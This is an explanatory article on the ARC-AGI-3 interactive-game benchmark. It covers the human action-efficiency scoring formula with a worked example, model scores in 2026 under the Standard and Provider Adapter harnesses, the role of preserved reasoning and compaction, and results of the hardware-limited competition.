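Even when a benchmark's games are secret, a developer can generate many similar ones and train a model on them. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened, deliberately or not, with ARC Prize's two earlier benchmarks, which consist of static grid puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used those puzzles' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. ARC Prize therefore designed the new hidden games to differ from the public ones. This makes them a harder test of generalisation than new Procgen seeds, but a score still can't show how much a model has trained on similar games.

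### Counting actions against people

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize says on this basis that humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

For each level, the human baseline $h_l$ is the middle result among the people who completed it, ranked by number of actions. With an even number of people, it is the slower of the two middle results. If the agent completes level $l$ in $a_l$ actions, its score for that level is

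$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

A level the agent doesn't complete scores zero. Later levels count for more, with level $l$ having weight $l$. If the agent completes the first $k$ of $n$ levels, the score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The benchmark score, relative human action efficiency, is the average of $E$ over all games. The formula here follows *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that plays these games. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.

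For example, suppose an agent completes four levels of a six-level game.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 25 | 50 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 1.15 | 4 | 4.60 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 6 | 0 |

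The weighted scores add up to 7.63 and the weights to 21, so the agent scores 36% for the game. It could have scored at most 10/21, or 47.6%, from those four levels.

Because of the squaring, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. In official tests of commercial models, ARC Prize ends the run when an agent has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Thinking and running code don't count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as its developer is willing to pay.

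### From below 1% to 62.7%

Scores depend on the set of games and on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. The table gives the main results for 2026.

| Month | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.50% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Semi-private | Standard | 0.40% |
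| March | GPT-5.4 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.20% |
| March | Grok-4.20 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.10% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with reasoning kept | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter, with reasoning kept | 99.9% |

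ARC Prize's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives a figure of 0.26% for "frontier AI" without naming a model, so that figure can't replace any of the March results above.

ARC Prize next examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize attributed the low scores to three recurring reasoning errors. OpenAI's later experiments suggested another cause for at least some of the poor performance.

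### What the model is allowed to remember

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard harness was causing its models to lose information from earlier turns. A reasoning model writes private notes before it answers, and the harness deleted these notes after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol still had access to its past moves and the brief comments it had made with them, but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

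OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI considers these the right test conditions because it uses both settings in training and in its own products.

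ARC Prize kept its harness simple because a special harness can contain its designers' insights into certain games, which raise the score without making the model better at learning new ones. Before the launch, researchers had built special harnesses around a few public games, and ARC Prize tried them on others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% in BP35. NVIDIA (2026) later raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100% with its own agent system, but this was on the public games, which designers can study in advance.

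OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain no information about any game. François Chollet, who created the benchmark series, largely accepted their use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he regards general settings as fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found it acceptable if reports state the settings and the cost.

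The same article compares OpenAI's 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's figure comes from the easier public games, while Opus 5 had quadrupled an earlier record that was apparently the official 7.8%.

### GPT-6 Astra under both conditions

By September, ARC Prize was testing models with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features built by the model's developer, which for GPT-6 Astra are preserved reasoning and compaction. A model's score therefore depends partly on how well it takes notes in the Standard harness, and on how good its developer's memory system is in the Provider Adapter harness.

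GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. These scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but the model still scored 98.6% with the adapter at the maximum level. Effort made little difference with the adapter, where even the lowest setting gave 96.7%, but scores with the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. As with sampled and greedy play on Procgen, the same network can score very differently depending on how researchers run it. OpenAI's launch page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports only the 99.9%.

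Preserved reasoning also made the test cheaper. The best run with the adapter cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run. Over 55 games, these totals come to about $340 and $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they solved.

With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Most of this advantage doesn't show in the final score because each game's score is capped at 100%. The baseline is a middling human result, so these figures don't show that the model beat the best human player on each level.

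ARC Prize found that once a strong model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even after the models could finish the games.

The adapter seems the better condition for comparing models with people, because it lets models remember their own thoughts between moves, as people do. The Standard harness remains useful for comparing models with each other, because scores near 100% with the adapter leave little room to rank them. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Standard ranking with 81.2%. ARC Prize still holds that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

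### The competition on limited hardware

Entrants in the annual competition submit a complete system, which has nine hours to play hidden games on a single graphics processor without internet access. They may design it specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so a score reflects their knowledge of this kind of game as well as the system's ability to learn.

StochasticGoose, an agent from the company Tufa Labs, won a preview contest in 2025 with an approach closer to those in the rest of the field. It used reinforcement learning to train a convolutional network to predict which actions would change the screen, then concentrated its search on those actions. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up, which built a map of the frames it had encountered, scored 6.71%. Both agents depended on exploring widely enough to come across a solution.

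Tufa Labs also won the 2026 competition, with 72.56%, according to Faisal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100%, and nobody won that prize.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which uses a compressed open-source language model. The agent tests its ideas about a game by trying short sequences of actions, and it saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files that it can consult later. As in RL², the agent learns a new game without training its weights on it. One version switched to different weights after six hours, but those had been trained beforehand with reinforcement learning.

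Results varied widely even among entries built for these games. Frieder reports 75.56% on the public leaderboard, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports 16.53% for another system under the same nine-hour limit. The public leaderboard ranks entries while a contest is running, so Frieder's score doesn't show that the system would have beaten the winner's final score.

### Deterministic games with fixed goals

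ARC Prize does not treat a nearly perfect score as proof of general intelligence, because its games have a narrow format, deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so an agent can learn from one careful experiment what would take many attempts on Frozen Lake's slippery ice.

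A closed-ended goal also makes some mistakes easier to notice, because the level usually doesn't end if the agent has misunderstood what it is supposed to do. The agent can then try something else. BASALT's Minecraft tasks have no automatic check, because people judge the results afterwards. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests whether an agent can discover a goal that the game checks automatically, which is easier than inferring what a person wants from a few demonstrations.
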